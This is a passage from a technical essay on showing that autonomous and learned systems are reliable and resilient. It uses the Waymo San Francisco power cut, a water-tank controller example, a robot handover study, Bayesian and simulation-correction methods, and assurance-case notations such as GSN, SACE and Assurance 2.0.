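Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest, workers had to retrieve it. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also says the cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters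 on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the same day, which looks like a success if each intersection counts as a trial. But the crossings were not independent, because all the cars depended on the same remote staff. To support a claim about how the fleet handles large power cuts, each power cut should count as one trial, and the fleet failed this one.

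An invented example shows how such a failure can appear suddenly. Suppose 800 cars each reach a dark signal after every ten minutes of driving, and the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the cars request help at one signal in five, the staff receive about 16 requests a minute and keep up. If they request help at one signal in three, the queue grows until about 200 cars are standing still, each waiting ten minutes. With 80 cars, the staff would receive fewer than three requests a minute even at the higher rate, so a trial with the smaller fleet would not reveal the problem.

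Waymo's explanation fits this pattern. It introduced the confirmation requests when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, which may have made the delays worse. Waymo's depots also lost power, so it had begun calling cars back by about 3 p.m. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

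The crash statistics don't include any of this, because Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches one of its cars. A stationary car that holds up an ambulance isn't counted. Waymo's update, with data to the end of that month, still showed 92% fewer crashes with deaths or serious injuries. That figure may well be correct, since a car that stops when it is uncertain is unlikely to injure anyone, but it measures safety rather than resilience.

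Waymo told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because the cars had handled the great majority of dark signals and it had already made improvements. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees. In a Reuters analysis carried by LexisNexis, he argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Koopman has the better argument, because an earthquake could damage roads, phone networks and depots at once, and success at individual dark signals is little evidence that the cars would cope with that combination. The city also lacks some of the figures it would need to judge the recovery. At a March 2026 hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many cars each remote employee was responsible for.

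### Updates and changed conditions

After the power cut, Waymo began alerting staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and added a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. These changes should shorten the queue, but a car may now cross a dark signal that it would previously have asked about, so the 7,000 earlier crossings are weaker evidence about the new software. To test the changes properly, Waymo would need another large power cut or a drill that puts the same load on remote staff.

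The strictest approach is to restart the count after every update. If the water company updates its network every six months, each version will be in use for one power cut on average, so there will never be enough evidence about any one version. But ignoring updates would be worse, since a single retraining can change the network's output for every input.

The company can keep some of the old evidence by feeding the new version the recorded readings from each past power cut, starting at least a day before the cut so that the replay includes the decisions that set the tank's starting level. If the new version gives the same command at every step, the tank would have behaved in the same way, and the old success counts for the new version too. Once a command differs, the recorded readings no longer match what the new version would have caused, and the company has to simulate the rest. If 17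 of 20 recorded cuts replay identically, the new version has 17 successes and three untested cases. The company shouldn't drop those three, because they are the cases in which the update changes the commands.

Another approach is to assume that each repair improves the software and to extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli examined this with data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The third repair cut the failure rate by a factor of about 40, while the fourth cut it by only a fifth, so the trend is a poor guide to the effect of the next repair. They also calculated how long testers would need to get this program to a one in a billion chance of failure per ten-hour mission. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take about 340,000 years.

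Evidence can also expire when the software stays the same. If a share q of future power cuts belongs to a kind that the trial never included, and the controller succeeds in at least a share s of the others, the trial supports an overall success rate of only

(1 − q) × s.

Suppose the company has shown a 99% success rate for cuts caused by equipment faults, and ice storms then begin to cause one cut in 20. Until the company has evidence about ice storms, the trial supports a success rate of 94% across all cuts (0.95 × 99%).

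Companies and regulators have to decide when a change is large enough to require new evidence. The California Public Utilities Commission asked whether robotaxi companies should submit a new statement about their on-road experience when a change to their operating domain affects passenger safety. Waymo argued that this makes sense for companies introducing a new driving system, but not for an established one that is expanding. In August 2026, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai.

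Waymo's argument is reasonable when the new streets resemble the old ones, but weaker when the expansion adds a condition missing from the record. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to operate without drivers in four cities, including Denver, which gets regular snow. The 271 million miles include hardly any driving in snow, so they can't show how often the cars would crash in a Denver winter, or how many would stop and ask for help in the same snowstorm.

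## Combining proof, simulation and field results on one claim

The water company can't establish claim R with a field trial alone, because it would have to wait 150 years for natural power cuts to produce the 299 successes it needs. But it also has a proof and thousands of simulated cuts. It can compare the results of the three methods and investigate any differences. It can treat the proof as a reason to trust the controller before the trial starts, so that the trial needs fewer successes. Or it can use the trial to correct the success rate from the simulation.

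### One robot handover, tested in three ways

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) applied all three methods to one claim in *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. Farrell and colleagues still use this work as a case study. A humanoid robot called BERT 2 picks up a table leg and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. At least 95% of handovers had to succeed for factory use, and at least 60% for research use.

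Webster and colleagues started with probabilistic model checking, a kind of formal verification that produces a probability instead of a yes or no. An engineer lists the states the system can be in and assigns a probability to each step between them. A program, here PRISM, then computes the exact probability of reaching a chosen state, such as a completed handover, by accounting for every path through the model. A later version of the handover model had about 15,600 states, and PRISM took about 40 seconds to build and check it.

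The estimated success rate changed a good deal during the study.

| Step | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model checking, original model | 99.9995% |
| Simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Trials with ten people, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Simulation after retuning, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| Model checking, revised model | 88.0% |

The original model gave such a high figure because it left out the chance of the robot dropping the leg, and because it let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three were right. Webster and colleagues had no measurements yet, so they assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time. All three are then right in 86% of readings (0.95³), and the chance that six readings in a row fail is less than one in 100,000.

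The simulator ran the robot's real control code with a physics model, and the simulated robot dropped the leg in about a fifth of the runs. This exposed the omission in the formal model but overstated the drop rate. When Webster and colleagues had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times, it dropped the leg only three times.

In the trials, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. The pressure sensor missed the person's pull in seven of the failures, the motion-tracking system lost track of the leg in three, and the robot dropped the leg in two. Webster and colleagues then retuned the simulator to match these results. They gave it more realistic physical properties, made the simulated tracking system lose the leg in 3.1% of readings, and lowered the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error.

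Entering the measured sensor failure rates into the formal model left the result at almost 100%, because the model still allowed repeated readings. But the measured rates were per handover, not per reading. The pressure sensor failed when people pulled too gently, so another reading would probably have failed too. Limiting each sensor to one reading in the model lowered the result to 90.0%. Including dropped legs lowered it to 88.2%, and also including a software crash lowered it to 88.0%.

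Only the simulation had revealed that crash. In one of the 500 runs, the robot's control program stopped because the motion-planning software didn't respond in time, and nobody had written code to handle this. If the crash occurs in one handover in 500, there is an 82% chance that 100 trials won't include it. Webster and colleagues accept that the crash may never happen on the real robot, whose computer has a different workload, but they kept it in the model to be cautious.

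### What the agreement is worth

Webster and colleagues conclude that three matching results justify more confidence than any one method could. However, the match is partly built in, because they adjusted both models to reproduce the failure rates from the trials. The final model-checking result is simply the product of the success rates for the pressure sensor, the tracking, the grip and the software:

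0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880.

All of these except the software's rate come from the trials, so the model mostly repeats the evidence from the same 12 failures. A better check would be to use the tuned models to predict the results of new trials, such as handovers to people who haven't practised, and then run those trials.

The evidence about the success rate is therefore still 88 successes in 100 handovers, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 94%, entirely below the factory requirement. If the robot's true success rate were 95%, the probability of 12 or more failures in 100 handovers would be less than 1%.

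That calculation treats the 100 handovers as independent, but two of the ten people account for seven of the 12 failures. If each person counts as one observation, the interval widens to roughly 78% to 98%, which includes 95%. The results still don't show that the robot meets the factory requirement, but the evidence that it falls short is weaker than the first calculation suggests. The retuned models can't settle this because they contain no further information about how people differ. The robot clearly meets the 60% requirement under both calculations.

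Cross-checking was most useful when the methods disagreed. Without the simulation, Webster and colleagues might have believed the 99.9995% until the trials. The other requirements also show how one method can cover what another leaves out:

- The robot had to start at a restricted speed. It failed to do so in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model didn't include speed settings.
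- The robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. The trials never tested this because everyone was ready. The simulation tested it 53 times, and the robot passed each time.
- The robot must let go if the person is ready. It passed all 446 simulated tests but only 88 of 98 real ones. The simulation's pass/fail monitor counted a person as ready only when the sensors did, so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

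If the methods' results still differ after every attempt to find out why, Webster and colleagues suggest claiming the lowest figure. With results of 92%, 93% and 98%, the claim would be "92% or greater". This is reasonable only if at least one method doesn't overestimate the true figure, and the claim should also allow for sampling error.

### Using a proof to reduce the number of trials

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine evidence from a proof and a trial. Before the trial, an engineer assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities form the prior, which the trial results then update. But nobody can justify a separate probability for every possible failure rate of a pump controller.

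In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can justify and assume the worst about the rest. According to Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011. Strigini and Povyakalo developed it in 2013 for software that may contain no faults.

Let θ be the probability, before the trial, that the deployed system is free of the failure. The company wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p. With probability 1 − θ the system has some unknown failure rate, and the worst case is a rate just above p. Any lower rate would satisfy the claim, while a higher rate would be more likely to cause a failure during the trial. A system with a failure rate just above p gets through n power cuts with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ, while a fault-free system always does. After n successes,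 the belief that the failure rate is at most p is therefore at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

For R's limit of one failure in 100 power cuts, the formula gives these results.

| θ before the trial | Belief after 20 successes | Successes needed for 95% belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 512 |
| 50% | 55% | 293 |
| 70% | 74% | 209 |
| 90% | 92% | 75 |
| 95% | 96% | none |

With θ at 90%, the company could stage one power cut a week and finish in about 17 months, instead of almost six years for 299 cuts. With θ at 50%, it would save only six cuts. (Unlike the 95% in the failure-free test, the formula's 95% is the probability that this controller is good.)

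The table also shows that a short trial adds little confidence. Success in every natural power cut over ten years would raise a belief of 90% to only 92%, and almost all of that final confidence would still come from θ.

The method suits systems that engineers can test many times. One of Salako and Zhao's examples is a nuclear reactor protection system that must fail in no more than one demand in 10,000. If θ is 70%, the formula requires about 21,000 failure-free tests for 95% belief, while the ordinary failure-free test requires about 30,000. The method can also supply the input probabilities for model checking. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses it to estimate the chance of catastrophic failures when engineers have only failure-free data.

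A single failure can reduce the worst-case belief to zero. It shows that the system isn't fault-free, and the company has given no reason to expect a failure rate between zero and p. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the same problem in a closely related calculation, the chance that the next m demands all succeed. To avoid it, the company would also have to justify a probability that the failure rate is low but not zero, say between one in 10,000 and one in 200.

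This caution can require much more testing. Under a conventional prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. When Salako and Muhammad kept only three probabilities from that prior and assumed the worst about the rest, the number of demands needed rose to between 39,000 and 47,000, depending on which three they kept.

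### Where θ could come from

θ is not the probability that the theorem is correct. It is the probability that the whole deployed system, including the code, the pumps and the sensors, never misses R. Strictly speaking, θ is zero for the tank, because a long enough power cut empties any tank.

Salako and Zhao's more general version solves this problem. Here θ is the probability that the failure rate is at most some small value ε, and the worst-case belief becomes

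θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Suppose the company is 90% sure that the tank misses R in at most one power cut in 200. It then needs 149 successes instead of 75, because a system that sometimes fails is harder to distinguish from one that fails too often.

To justify the 90%, the company could list everything that might stop the proof from holding for the real tank and estimate the probability of each. Suppose it allows a 1% chance of an error in the verifier, 2% for the code around the network, 4% for the plant model and 3% for the assumed lengths of power cuts. The chance that at least one of these is wrong can't be more than their sum, 10%, even if the errors are related, so θ is at least 90%.

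The arithmetic is sound, but the percentages are judgments, and past experience suggests they may be too optimistic. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in all three verified distributed systems they examined, mostly in the code around the proved part. A 3% doubt about the assumed lengths of power cuts also looks too low, given that only 20 cuts are on record.

Salako and Muhammad mention other evidence that could support a prior, such as successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of reused code, and the quality of the development process. They say researchers still need to work out how best to turn such varied evidence into probabilities. They also warn that the prior strongly influences the result when requirements are extremely strict.

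The defensible value of θ also depends on the kind of system. Salako and Zhao think a reactor protection system may be simple enough to contain no faults, but they don't expect this of self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning. The tank's controller is in between. It is learned, but small enough for a verifier to check completely, and a simple fallback controller can limit what it does. A θ well above zero is defensible, but a θ of 90% would require good evidence about the code and the plant in addition to the proof.

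### When one success makes the next more likely

The formulas so far assume that the outcomes of different power cuts are independent. Salako and Zhao also work out what happens if the engineer doubts this. Let φ be the probability, before the trial, that outcomes tend to repeat. If the system may be free of the failure, then however many successes follow, the worst-case belief can't rise above

θ / (θ + (1 − p)φ).

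With θ at 90%, φ at 5% and p at 1%, the limit is 94.8%, so a 5% doubt about independence is enough to stop the company from ever reaching 95%.

A long run of successes may mean that the tank is reliable, or that the trial can't reveal a failure, perhaps because every power cut was easy to handle or because the monitor doesn't record failures properly. More successes of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

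If the system can't be completely free of the failure, more successes eventually lower the worst-case confidence in it. Even a good system should fail occasionally, so a very long perfect record suggests a problem with the trial. Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can then leave an engineer more confident than none at all. Although the failures don't make the system itself look better, they show that the trial's outcomes aren't perfectly correlated.

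The company can check its monitor by staging a power cut that should make the tank violate R. If the tank is at 4 m and the town is drawing its maximum, a two-hour cut lowers the level to 2.4 m. This is above the 1 m floor, but refilling to 5 m takes another six and a half hours, so the tank misses R's deadline. If the monitor records this test as a success, the company can't rely on the earlier successes either.

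### Correcting a simulation with matched trials

Instead of starting from a proof, the company can start from the simulated success rate and use real power cuts to measure how far it is off. It simulates many cuts and also simulates each real cut under the same conditions. The estimate is

average of all simulations + average of (real result − simulated result),

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and the second average covers only the matched cuts.

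Suppose the tank recovers in 93% of 10,000 simulated cuts. In 200 matched cuts, the simulated tank recovers 184 times and the real one 180 times, so the simulated recovery rate is two percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 93% gives a corrected estimate of 91%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It works even if the simulator is biased, as long as the matched cuts are a random sample of the cuts the claim covers.

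The correction makes the estimate more precise only if the simulator predicts individual outcomes well. If the real tank succeeds 90% of the time, 200 trials alone give a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.021. The table shows the effect of adding a very large number of simulated trials that also succeed 90% of the time.

| Matched trials on which simulator and reality agree | Standard error, simulator at full weight | Standard error, simulator at its best weight |
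|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 91% | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 80% | 0.032 | 0.021 |

If the simulator agrees with field results 95% of the time, 200 field trials are as informative as 360 without a simulator. If it agrees 80% of the time, they are only as informative as 90 trials. Agreement of 80% is worse than chance, because two unrelated systems that each succeed 90% of the time would agree 82% of the time.

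The company can avoid the loss by giving the simulator less weight. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply every simulated result by a coefficient β. The best β depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. If n is the number of matched trials and k the number of extra simulations, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × (variance of a single real result).

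When ρ is zero, the best β is zero and the estimate depends on the trials alone. When ρ is 0.7 and there are many simulations, the variance falls by about half. Engineers have to estimate β from the matched trials, so with few trials they can still give the simulator too much weight.

### Results from robots and cars

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a robot arm that picks up and moves objects. Each experiment used 60 matched trials and hundreds or thousands of extra simulations. For one learned controller, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was more than 20%.

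These savings are smaller than Luo and colleagues' formula would suggest, probably because Badithela and colleagues kept the simulator at full weight and used cautious intervals that are valid for any number of trials.

For the second controller, they then removed the hardest of four starting positions. The correlation fell to −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator had correctly distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but couldn't predict which attempts from the easy positions would fail. A digital twin of the tank might likewise show that long power cuts are harder than short ones without predicting which short ones will cause trouble.

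The differences between real and simulated results limit how narrow the interval can get, however many simulations the company runs. The best version of the method reached this limit within 5,000 extra simulations, and going up to 50,000 made almost no difference. Past that point, the company can improve the estimate only with more matched trials or a better simulator.

Luo and colleagues achieved a much larger gain with cars when estimating the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. With 138 matched scenes and 781 extra simulated ones, their estimate was as precise as one from 807 real scenes. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, perhaps partly because the simulator reconstructs each scene from the recording of the real drive. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than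 half a percent. They then trained a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one, which used up some of the matched trials and lowered the variance by about 6%.

Choosing matched trials carefully could also save effort. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that chooses which conditions to test next within a limit of 100 real trials. But the correction above assumes a random sample, so a company that deliberately picks the most informative power cuts would have to reweight the results.

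For claim R, the method's biggest limitation is that it works best for averages. Luo and colleagues say it may miss rare, serious failures. Suppose the twin recovers in 99.4% of simulated power cuts and agrees with the real tank in all 20 recorded ones. The average correction is zero, but with 20 matched cuts, the two could disagree as often as 14% of the time (at 95% confidence). To support a success rate of 99%, the company would have to show that the real tank fails when the twin recovers in at most 0.4% of cuts. That would take about 750 matched cuts with no such case. The company would need fewer cuts if it ignored the simulator, because 299 recoveries in a row by the real tank would support the same rate.

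The method is more useful for estimating the average of a quantity that varies from one power cut to the next, such as recovery time, because every matched cut provides a measurement even if the tank never misses the deadline.

### Errors that the sources share

A proof and a simulation can miss the same fault because they rely on the same flawed plant model. Suppose each method misses a fault in the tank's controller 10% of the time, and six of those ten percentage points come from mistakes in the shared model. The two methods then both miss the fault about 6% of the time, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent.

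The table lists five possible errors in the tank example and which kinds of evidence would reveal them.

| Error | Proof | Simulation | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pumps deliver less than 600 m³ an hour | no | not if it uses the same figure | yes |
| A relay delays the pumps' restart by 30 minutes | no | no | yes, at the first drill |
| The level sensor reads 30 cm too high | no | not if the twin was tuned with its data | not if the same sensor records the result |
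| An ice storm causes a longer cut than any on record | no, but it states the longest cut it covers | no | only if such a storm occurs |
| R should also have required a minimum pressure at the tap | no | no | only if someone checks the taps |

Combining evidence handles a shared error like the relay well, because the proof and the simulation agree but the first drill contradicts both. In a cross-check, the company would notice the difference and look for the cause. Under conservative Bayesian inference, a missed deadline would remove the belief that the tank never fails. In a corrected simulation, it would lower the estimated success rate.

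None of the three combination methods detects the faulty sensor. The company records a recovery to 5 m when the tank is actually at 4.7 m. At peak demand, the tank needs another 45 minutes to reach 5 m, so some recorded successes are failures. The cross-check still shows agreement, the false successes raise the Bayesian belief, and the correction compares the simulator with false readings. A dipstick or a second sensor of a different type would reveal the problem.

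Webster and colleagues' study had a similar weakness. They checked the robot's speed and its distance from people with the robot's own sensors, which were the best they had, but they recommend independent sensors for real projects. They also advise against using one formal model for both model checking and testing, because any mistake in the model would affect both results.

The company can look for shared inputs by changing one number at a time. If it lowers the pump capacity in its database from 600 to 550 m³ an hour and the results of both the proof and the simulation change, both depend on that figure. Their agreement is then no evidence that the figure is right, so the company should measure the pumps.

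The same data can also be counted twice. Suppose the company checks the plant model against its 20 recorded power cuts and sets θ at 90% based on that check. If it then counts the same 20 cuts as successes in the trial, the formula raises its belief to 92% without any new evidence. The company can use the cuts for either purpose, but it should choose one before it looks at the results.

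## Assurance cases and what infrastructure regulators ask for

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. The water company needs one for the resilience claim R because its proof, power-cut records and drills each support a different part of R, and a reviewer must be able to check each part separately.

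### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pumps deliver 600 m³ an hour". Evidence is a record of something observed or computed, such as a flow measurement or a verifier's output. An argument step explains why evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. Engineers draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

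Two notations are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence uses the terms above. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed in 1998, calls a claim a goal, an argument step a strategy and a piece of evidence a solution. GSN also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, according to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026).

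A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two types in *Assurance 2.0*. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak or doesn't fit the claim, for example because the company measured the pumps' flow before it replaced their motors. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a drill in which the pumps delivered only 550 m³ an hour. The company can resolve a defeater by showing that it doesn't apply, or by changing the system or the case.

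Bloomfield and Rushby want every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. In many existing assurance cases, the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. Suppose the company argues that the tank is safe because it has dealt with overflow, low water and sensor faults. This step becomes deductive only if the company adds a side claim that there are no other hazards, and that claim needs its own evidence. If there is none yet, the engineer can include the side claim without support as a reminder that something is missing.

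### A case for the tank

The neural network might leave the tank too low when the power fails, so the company first adds a fallback controller. This controller takes over whenever the level reading drops below 6.6 m and runs the pumps at full rate until the level recovers. The case for R then has four claims.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. In the model, the tank meets R's floor and deadline after any power cut of up to three hours that starts with the level at 6.5 m or higher | a reachable-set proof |
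| 2. In at least 99.8% of cuts, the installed system behaves as the model assumes | software checks, measurements and 29 staged power cuts |
| 3. At most 0.5% of cuts last longer than three hours | regional records of 2,000 cuts, four of them longer than three hours |
| 4. At most 0.3% of cuts start with the level below 6.5 m | a proof about the fallback controller; in the same records, one cut came within a day of the previous one |

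R follows deductively from these claims. The tank can fail to meet R only if the cut is too long, the level is too low at the start or the installed system departs from the model. At least one of these happens in at most 0.5% + 0.3% + 0.2% = 1% of cuts.

The proof of claim 1 allows ten minutes for the pumps to restart. In a three-hour power cut at maximum demand, the tank level falls from 6.5 m to about 4 m before the pumps are running again, and it is back at 5 m five and three-quarter hours after the power failed.

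Claim 4 needs the regional records as well as a proof, because the fallback can't refill the tank without power, and the tank would still be low if a second cut came soon after the first. At 95% confidence, one such case in 2,000 supports a rate of at most 0.24%, and four long cuts in 2,000 support a rate of at most 0.46%, both within the limits. A reviewer could still object that the town gets its power through a single line in a forest, while most of the region doesn't. This weakens the evidence for both claims until the company shows that cuts in the town are similar to those elsewhere in the region.

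Claim 2 is the link from the verified model to the installed controller. Without it, the case would establish R only for an equation. It depends on several smaller claims:

- The software on site is the version that the verifier checked. The company can compare digital fingerprints of the files.
- The sensor's readings reach the controller in the right units. Replaying recorded readings through both the installed software and the verified model would expose a scaling error.
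- The pumps reach 600 m³ an hour within ten minutes of the power's return. Flow measurements and drills test this.
- The town never draws more than 400 m³ an hour, according to its demand records.
- The level sensor is accurate to 3 cm, according to checks with a dipstick.

The step from these claims to claim 2 needs a side claim that the list includes everything the proof assumes. The list leaves out the assumption that the tank doesn't leak, and a leak would also make the model wrong. A reviewer who notices this has found a defeater, which the company can resolve with a leak test.

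The drills are a more serious problem because 29 staged cuts without a failure support a success rate of only 90%, and claim 2 requires 99.8%. The company would need about 1,500 drills to support 99.8% directly. For now, the case supports a success rate of about 89% for R. The company could claim 89%, collect records of restarts from identical pumps at other sites, or install a second set of pumps with a separate relay.

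### SACE and Assurance 2.0

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) helps engineers decide which claims to include in a safety case. Its method has eight stages. In each stage, engineers produce part of the safety case by filling in a template with the details of their system.

The top claim in SACE is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The argument then has separate parts for operation inside and outside the conditions for which engineers designed the system. Inside those conditions, engineers have to identify the hazardous scenarios, specify how the system should operate safely, derive requirements for each level of the design and verify that the system meets them.

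If the engineer uses a proof for that last step, the template requires separate claims that the proved properties capture the intent of the safety requirement, that the model represents the system and its surroundings accurately enough, and that the analysis is trustworthy. The first two claims correspond to the requirement gap and the model gap that Krentsel and colleagues describe. SACE treats the link from model to installed system much as the tank's case does.

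Hawkins and colleagues advise caution with formal methods for autonomous systems, because the engineer has to defend every simplification in the model, and they recommend combining proof with testing. This advice makes sense for a robot in a crowded street, but the tank's model is so simple that the proof is one of the easiest parts of the case to defend.

SACE covers work up to deployment for a single autonomous system, and assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". Because it is a safety method, it doesn't cover how fast service returns. A system outside its intended conditions needs a strategy that minimises risk, which for many machines could mean stopping. Waymo's cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut and blocked the streets. An operator who uses SACE for a resilience claim would have to add claims about recovery.

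Assurance 2.0 specifies less than SACE about what a case should contain and more about how strong each step must be. For example, SACE marks a list of hazards as a point that needs further support, and the engineer argues elsewhere that the list is complete. In Assurance 2.0, completeness is a side claim in the main argument, and the step is invalid without it. The evidence could be the same under both methods, but missing evidence is harder to overlook in Assurance 2.0. The company could take its list of claims from SACE and still require every step to be deductive.

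Bloomfield and Rushby consider the case finished when the engineers have searched thoroughly for defeaters and there is no credible doubt left that would change the conclusion. Some doubts will always remain, but the engineers must know about them and have deliberately accepted them.

### Should confidence be a number?

Assurance 2.0 requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure of this, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

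(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

The measure is close to 1 for strong evidence in favour of the claim, zero for evidence that has no bearing on it, and negative for evidence against it. Suppose the claim is that the pumps restart within ten minutes, and they do so in a drill. If that outcome has a probability of 95% when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the measure is 0.9. A year in which nobody had to restart the pumps is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so it scores zero.

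Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that judges whether tests passed. Engineers had validated the program on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation provides no evidence about the changed requirements, so its weight for the new version is zero. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend calculating the measure. They think the main benefit comes from asking the question and answering it with "low", "medium" or "high".

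Whether to put a number on confidence in the whole case is harder to decide. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can express confidence in a case, and they calculate probabilities only for cases that are already logically sound. Their *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) lists probability as one of four perspectives, along with the soundness of the argument, the search for defeaters and the risks that remain. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) proposes a new way to calculate confidence that accounts for how much the smaller claims depend on one another.

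This dependence changes the combined confidence even in a small case. The statistical limits in the tank's claims 2, 3 and 4 each hold with 95% confidence. All three hold with about 86% confidence if the possible errors are unrelated, and with 95% if the errors always occur together. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the company can claim only 85%. None of these figures includes the chance that the proof is wrong or that the list of assumptions is incomplete, for which the company has no data.

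Another approach is to count defeaters. If the company has identified ten and resolved nine, it writes its confidence as 9|10, which is called a Baconian probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this method doesn't define how much each resolved defeater adds to confidence. A score of 9|10 looks reassuring even if the remaining defeater is that someone may have installed the wrong software. A company could also improve its score by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

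*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) finds significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a whole case. It cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence. The paper still uses Assurance 2.0, because even an unreliable absolute figure may help to compare cases before a decision.

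The sceptics have the better argument about giving the whole case a single confidence figure. Their objection doesn't apply to numbers inside the claims, such as R's 99%, which describes how often the tank recovers and can be checked by counting recoveries. Calculating confidence is most useful for finding the claim that contributes most of the doubt. In the tank's case that is clearly claim 2, and the company can see this without an overall figure.

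### Regenerating the case when the design changes

An assurance case becomes outdated when the system changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites a 2021 literature review by Cârlan and colleagues, which found that maintaining safety cases is mostly manual, costly and prone to error. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 paper, built a tool that automates part of this work and tried it on a model of a wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility.

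The robot visits four points in a fixed order and measures radiation at each. A separate program, the safety wrapper, checks commands before they reach the motors. It slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and stops it when radiation passes a higher one. In both cases, the wrapper ignores requests from the human operator and from the robot's navigation software.

Abeywickrama and colleagues verified this design with two model checkers. FDR4 explored all 209 states of the wrapper and proved that it never gets stuck and always behaves predictably. PRISM, which Webster and colleagues also used for their handover robot, computed probabilities such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone.

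When an engineer saves the file that lists the properties for PRISM, the tool reruns the checks and rewrites the assurance case in GSN. Each property becomes a goal with its latest result attached. In a similar tool for the tank, an engineer who replaced the pumps would update the maximum flow from 600 to 750 m³ an hour and rerun the checks. The proof that the level stays below 9 m would fail, and the case would show that claim as unsupported before anyone switched on the new pumps.

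Engineers have to manually link the FDR4 results to the case and add the labels meant to connect it to run-time monitors. Abeywickrama and colleagues have designed the parts of the method that would update the case during operation and after a change to the deployed robot, but they leave building them to future work. They also leave robots with learned components to future work, so the example doesn't show that the method works for a neural network. The robot is an illustration, and its model uses assumed probabilities of 1% for entering a forbidden zone on each move and 2% for critical radiation at each stop.

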